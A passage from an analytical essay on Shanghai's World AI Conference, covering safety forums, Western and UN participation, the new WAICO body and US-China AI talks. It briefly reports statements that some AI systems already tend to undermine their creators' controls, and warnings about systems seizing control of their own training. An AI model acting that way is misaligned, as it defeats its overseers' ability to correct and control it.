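That separate session was the first main WAIC session to focus on AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised it. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign government safety institutes. At the session, the head of a state-affiliated research academy warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Smaller safety events were already common. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. It hosted one of the 2024 forums, where Bengio spoke.

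The most prominent joint statement is the "Shanghai Consensus", which Dan Hendrycks, the adviser to xAI, signed. It came out of a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brought scientists and policy experts together in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The meeting took place just before WAIC and was not formally part of it. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, hosted it with Zhou's laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The "Shanghai Consensus" claimed that some existing AI systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Besides the safety assurances and red lines, it called for research into systems that are safe by design.

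IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories. They include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Hadfield, Yao, Max Tegmark of MIT, the former diplomat Fu Ying, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. Bowman's signature indirectly links Anthropic to WAIC, which the company did not attend, but it doesn't prove that he was in Shanghai. Hinton, for example, signed the statement from the group's Beijing meeting in March 2024, more than a year before he seems to have first visited China. IDAIS names Hinton, Russell and Hadfield among those who attended in Shanghai but does not name Bengio, so he may have taken part remotely.

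The scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Hinton, Schmidt, Mundie and Yao also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science, and told him that AI had to stay under human control. The official summaries of both meetings mention safety only in general terms and don't show whether the participants discussed any particular danger or proposal.

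Other meetings were private. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and research centres at Oxford and Tsinghua ran a workshop in 2025 on early warning and crisis coordination, under rules that let participants use what they heard without saying who said it. In 2026 CnAISDA held a closed evening session on testing advanced AI and on recognising one another's safety standards. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of WAIC delegations from the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. These were not necessarily government delegations.

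### Who came in 2026?

Thome lists well-known speakers from earlier years and writes that none of the Western technologists or former officials among them were present in 2026. The Westerners on the list are Musk, Kissinger, Hinton and Schmidt. Kissinger died in November 2023, and no report places the other three at the 2026 conference, so the claim seems to be correct as written.

Some prominent Western scientists still took part in 2026. Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026), a conference press release in a Thai newspaper, names two foreign Turing Award winners, Bengio and the American John Hopcroft. Bengio also took part in Concordia AI's safety forum. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the forum covered open-weight models, AI that improves itself and global governance. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part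 of 2022, also took part in the forum, though possibly by video.

The organisers counted 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal, according to China Daily, without naming them. Wang gave 12 for 2025, in a looser category of "prestigious international honors", so the number of prize-winners had barely changed. The count doesn't show how many were Western, and it presumably includes Yao, who spoke at the closed evening session. The clearest change was at the opening ceremony, where Xi and Guterres were now the main speakers. In earlier years, a Western celebrity had often appeared there.

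### Do famous guests help, or does the host use them?

The case for going is that some useful conversations are hard to have elsewhere. Alvin Wang Graylin, an American technology analyst who attended in 2026, found Chinese contacts willing to cooperate on safety but doubtful that Washington would keep its promises. Several brought up, unprompted, an international standard for testing AI, on the model of the UN's nuclear agency. He was most impressed by a proposal for cooperation that doesn't depend on trust, such as a shared vocabulary for reporting accidents. Its precedent was a 1972 agreement meant to prevent collisions between the American and Soviet navies. Some contacts complained that AI diplomacy had no one like Kissinger, with standing in both countries. A visitor such as Hinton can meet a vice-minister, though he can't negotiate for a government.

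Some signs suggest that Chinese thinking is moving toward the scientists' views. At the 2026 conference, a leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in his WAIC speech that year about systems that take control of their own training. Foreign visitors deserve little credit for either. Zheng gave his briefing three months before Hinton arrived, and Chinese scientists such as Yao had been signing joint warnings since 2023.

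Thome describes WAIC as an important vehicle for promoting China's technological might, and critics can point out that famous guests make that promotion more credible. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Schmidt on the "tremendous progress" of Chinese models, and an official Chinese statement after Musk's 2023 visit included his opposition to separating the US and Chinese economies. In Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao argued that attracting overseas experts could make Shanghai one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety.

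Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators used "safety" mainly to mean information security and control of content, including keeping politically sensitive topics out of AI answers. Western scientists who praise China's attention to safety may therefore unintentionally lend respectability to censorship. Promises made at WAIC are also easier to find than results. Chinese companies expanded their voluntary safety commitments at the 2025 conference, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from the list, and that no Chinese company had yet fulfilled the separate commitments some had made at a summit in Seoul. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

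What a guest's visit achieves probably depends on which part of the conference they attend. Most of the prestige comes from the opening ceremony, while most of the useful contact seems to happen in closed meetings. Musk's videos gave the organisers publicity but involved no exchange with Chinese researchers. Scientists can hold such talks away from WAIC, as they have through IDAIS. It met in Venice in 2024 and in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). But Chinese ministers and company heads are much easier to meet in Shanghai. Hinton gave his keynote and met Chen and Long on the same trip, but no public evidence shows whether he could have had the meetings without giving the speech.

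## Why do the UN and many governments come, while Washington keeps its distance?

UN agencies and developing countries come to WAIC largely because China offers them training, software and a place in a new organisation. The Trump administration has less use for these offers, and it opposes the sort of global AI rules that Chinese leaders call for at the conference. It talks to China about AI in direct meetings between the two governments instead.

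### The UN's representatives

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, attended in July 2025 and met Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, on the opening day. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025), Gill commended China's role in governing AI and said he wanted more practical cooperation. Ma said China supported the UN as the main channel for that work. The ministry's account is only a few sentences long and would probably have left out any criticism.

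The next day Gill led a delegation to Fudan University, as Zhou (2025) reported in *UN officials visit Fudan University to promote AI cooperation*. According to PECC, a Pacific economic cooperation body, he spoke to students there, and Armida Alisjahbana, head of the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, was at a Shanghai research academy the same day. It is unclear whether Gill attended any other edition of the conference.

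Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN's telecommunication union (ITU), seems to have stayed in Geneva, and there appear to be no reports of her attending WAIC. In the week of WAIC 2025, she told AFP from Geneva that the world urgently needed a global approach to regulating AI (The Star, *Urgent need for 'global approach' on AI regulation*, 2025). A year later she welcomed delegates to the UN's own meeting on AI (Bogdan-Martin, *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Her agency runs a large AI conference in Geneva, so she may have had less need to attend the one in Shanghai.

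The UN's delegation in 2026 was far more senior. Guterres led it, and Alexander De Croo, a former Belgian prime minister who runs the UN Development Programme, came with him for three days. De Croo told the High-Level Meeting that most countries were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it, according to UNDP (2026). He also met the science minister and the mayor of Shanghai, and spoke at two university forums.

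### What Guterres said

Guterres sent a video to the 2025 opening and called AI regulation "a defining test of international cooperation" in it (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). On 16 July 2026 he attended the signing of the WAICO agreement, and he spoke at the opening ceremony the next morning.

The UN's text of the speech, *Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2026), is mainly an argument about inequality. A third of humanity is still offline, and a few places hold most of the computing power, data and expertise. Private investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, but many developing countries get very little of it. Guterres concluded that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless the poor ones could build and adapt it themselves. He asked for support for two UN schemes, a network of training centres and a Global Fund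 for AI. More than 20 countries, including China, had already nominated institutions for the network, and he would soon make recommendations on the fund.

He also wanted common approaches to testing AI across borders and human control over every life-and-death decision. He asked AI companies to disclose their full environmental footprint and to run their systems on renewable power by 2030.

Guterres praised his hosts more than the occasion required. He called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" and described WAICO as the "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. UN News' *Guterres* (2026), the UN's own report of the speech, omits both remarks. An editor may have cut them as courtesies, but they are also the lines most likely to annoy Washington.

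China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026) that Guterres, speaking in private, "fully endorses" the main proposals in Xi's speech and offers the UN's support for WAICO. Guterres did not go that far in his public speech. He also said there that "Human rights must be protected", a subject Xi's speech that morning did not mention.

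### The Geneva dialogue and WAICO

Guterres told the audience in Shanghai that every nation needed a seat at the table, and that the UN had just built the table. He meant the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN members had called for it in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. An independent scientific panel advises the Dialogue. In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026).

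The dialogue is open to all UN members. WAICO has its own founding treaty and includes only the countries that choose to join. The treaty cites the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO is not a UN body.

The organisers in Geneva received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments put capacity building first, meaning skills, equipment and institutions for countries that lack them. Capacity building is also WAICO's main promise.

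### What Xi offered

Xi attended WAIC for the first time in 2026. He began his speech (Xi, 2026, *Full text*) with the 1956 workshop in New Hampshire where American researchers named the field. He then said that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country" and made four general proposals: open innovation, AI under human control, respect for different civilisations and a stronger role for the UN.

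Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Many observers took this as criticism of American export controls, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026), though he did not name the United States.

His specific promises were for developing countries. Over five years China would provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. It would also set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League. The training offer is modest, at about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. The free models that Chinese companies publish are probably worth much more to these countries, which can use them without attending anything.

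That openness may not last. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to close their models. Meanwhile, American policy had made the Chinese offer look better. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Nikkei Asia (*Xi dabbles in "AI diplomacy" at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs*, 2026) that China saw a chance to appear the more stable partner after the US applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude models.

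### Which governments came

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, Hun Manet and Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the 2026 opening. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) combines their speeches and Guterres's into one paragraph of praise for China, so it is hard to tell from it who said what. Hun Manet and Anutin also had business unrelated to AI. Their countries had clashed on their border late in 2025, and Nikkei Asia notes that Chinese state media presented their visit as part of Beijing's efforts to settle the dispute.

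Several governments sent senior officials to sign the WAICO agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to Russia's president. The 29 founders also included Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African countries and a dozen Asian ones (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). None was a major Western democracy. Brazil's government said it expected WAICO to narrow gaps in access to AI and help members do joint research, including on open-source systems.

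Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Most sent an ambassador or a more junior diplomat. By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

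The speakers at the 2025 opening included a Western government official, Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for AI. She talked about AI's uses in health care, farming and climate policy, according to City News Service's *WAIC 2025 opens in Shanghai with global calls for AI governance* (2025). China had taken part in France's global AI summit in Paris that February, so her visit returned the courtesy. It did not commit France to anything, and France did not join WAICO the following year.

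The main official accounts of the 2026 opening name no Western minister or envoy. That could reflect a colder mood in Europe, but a simpler explanation is that an envoy of Bouverot's rank would have been too junior to speak on a programme with Xi and three other national leaders. Lower-ranking Western officials may well have been among the delegates from 102 countries and organisations.

### Washington's alternative

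No American official appears among the speakers in accounts of the 2025 and 2026 openings either. A diplomat from the US consulate in Shanghai could have sat in the audience without journalists noticing, and reports on earlier editions are too patchy to show that Washington never sent anyone. The reasons for its distance have to be inferred from its general policy on AI.

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for less regulation at home, exports of American AI to allies, tighter enforcement of controls on chips, and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, told WAIC that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed the organisation that became WAICO. Sobhan reports that he also complained, without naming the United States, about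 chip shortages and limits on the exchange of talent.

The timing was probably a coincidence. An executive order in January had given the White House 180 days to produce its plan, and WAIC had also taken place in July in the two previous years. But the US government had just promised to resist Chinese influence in international bodies, so it had an obvious reason not to help launch a new one in Shanghai. That promise is the closest thing to an official explanation, although the plan doesn't mention WAIC.

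In June 2026 Washington signed an "AI Opportunity Statement" with 35 countries, giving it a coalition of its own. A person familiar with the administration's position told Reuters that only Kazakhstan had joined both the statement and WAICO. bne IntelliNews concludes from the small overlap that America's partners are reluctant to back the Chinese body. That is plausible, but some governments may have joined only one group because they weren't invited to the other. The count also predates the eight signatures of late July.

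### The Congress advisers and the American analysts

China's biggest technology companies have kept their distance from Washington too. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai to gather material for their annual report, the first such trip in seven years. The companies declined to meet them, Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, called the refusal "itself a data point".

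Analysts told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The companies could also have decided on their own to refuse. The commission examines China's technology as a security problem, and its recommendations can lead to new restrictions, so an interview is risky for a Chinese company and has little benefit. Chinese government officials did meet the visitors, which makes a blanket order from Beijing less likely.

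Independent American analysts had much better access that month. They included Graylin and Triolo, both fellows of the Asia Society, and Sacks, of New America. Triolo argued on his panel at WAIC for independent organisations to test advanced models. Sacks attended forums on AI agents, where speakers debated whether agents should be legally liable and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers.

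Graylin returned with a list of requests that Chinese contacts had for Washington. The most common was to remove companies from sanctions and export-control lists. Huawei was not among them because, he was told, it regards its listing as permanent. Contacts also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and offered to invest jointly in AI infrastructure in developing countries. Several argued that American chip controls made Chinese AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut back on testing. This may be true, but companies that want more chips also have an interest in making that argument.

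The visitors disagreed about how much Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI. Graylin thought proposals based on this danger would fail, and that the two countries should start with criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Triolo saw a major change since 2025 and called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist in Berlin, takes a position between them in DigiChina's forum. She writes that Xi's speech was his first known mention of AI systems escaping control, but finds it unclear whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean. Graylin was mostly describing regulators and laboratories, whose views may not yet reflect the speech.

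### Direct talks in autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. They were the first such talks under Trump. The Biden administration had held one round in Geneva in May 2024.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses "Super Intelligence" throughout because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a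 new AI safety* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As he described it, the agreement is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Both governments had scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

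These talks suggest that Washington objects to global rules more than to talking with China. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A private channel lets Trump cooperate on particular dangers without accepting rules that other countries have helped to write. WAIC would add little from his point of view, and it would give China the credit as host.

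### Is WAICO a rival to the UN?

Those who see the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a rival think China wants to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese AI. She adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been very successful, and that she would need to see a broader range of members before calling this one a success.

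What China has signed and said supports the view that WAICO complements the UN. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), the conference's closing text, gives the UN the central role in global governance, supports the Geneva dialogue and opens WAICO to all countries. Foreign minister Wang Yi told Guterres that helping the UN was one of WAICO's three purposes. China has also nominated a centre for the UN's training network. WAICO's programme of training and access to computing closely matches what Guterres wants his fund to pay for.

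Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do. That seems fair for training, because few countries have enough of it and two providers are better than one. It seems less fair for technical standards, because if WAICO members adopt one way of testing AI models and the UN later recommends another, companies and governments will have to choose between them. WAICO's first work programme should show whether it gives priority to training or standards.

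### Should Western governments engage?

Graylin argues that they should, because if they ignore WAICO, China will shape AI development in much of the world without them, just after the UN has recognised it as a priority. He suggests that they become observers at WAICO, help write its testing standards and connect its programmes to the UN fund, none of which requires full membership.

The argument for staying out is that Beijing gives up little by making such gestures, while they could do Washington a lot of harm. Western participation would make Chinese standards look like the product of an international consensus. Governments would also risk lending respectability to censorship, as visiting scientists do. If China does restrict exports of its best models, it will be doing what it condemns the United States for.

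Graylin largely accepts this account of China's motives but still favours limited cooperation if each side can check what the other does. His argument is convincing for technical work such as a shared test, which is useful even between adversaries. It is weaker for WAICO itself, because observers usually can't vote and may appear to endorse decisions they couldn't change. He also concedes that the United States lacks both the officials to run such an arrangement and the political support to sustain it. The two governments could start with the incident channel agreed in September, since using it will require a common vocabulary for AI accidents but won't require either to join an organisation.
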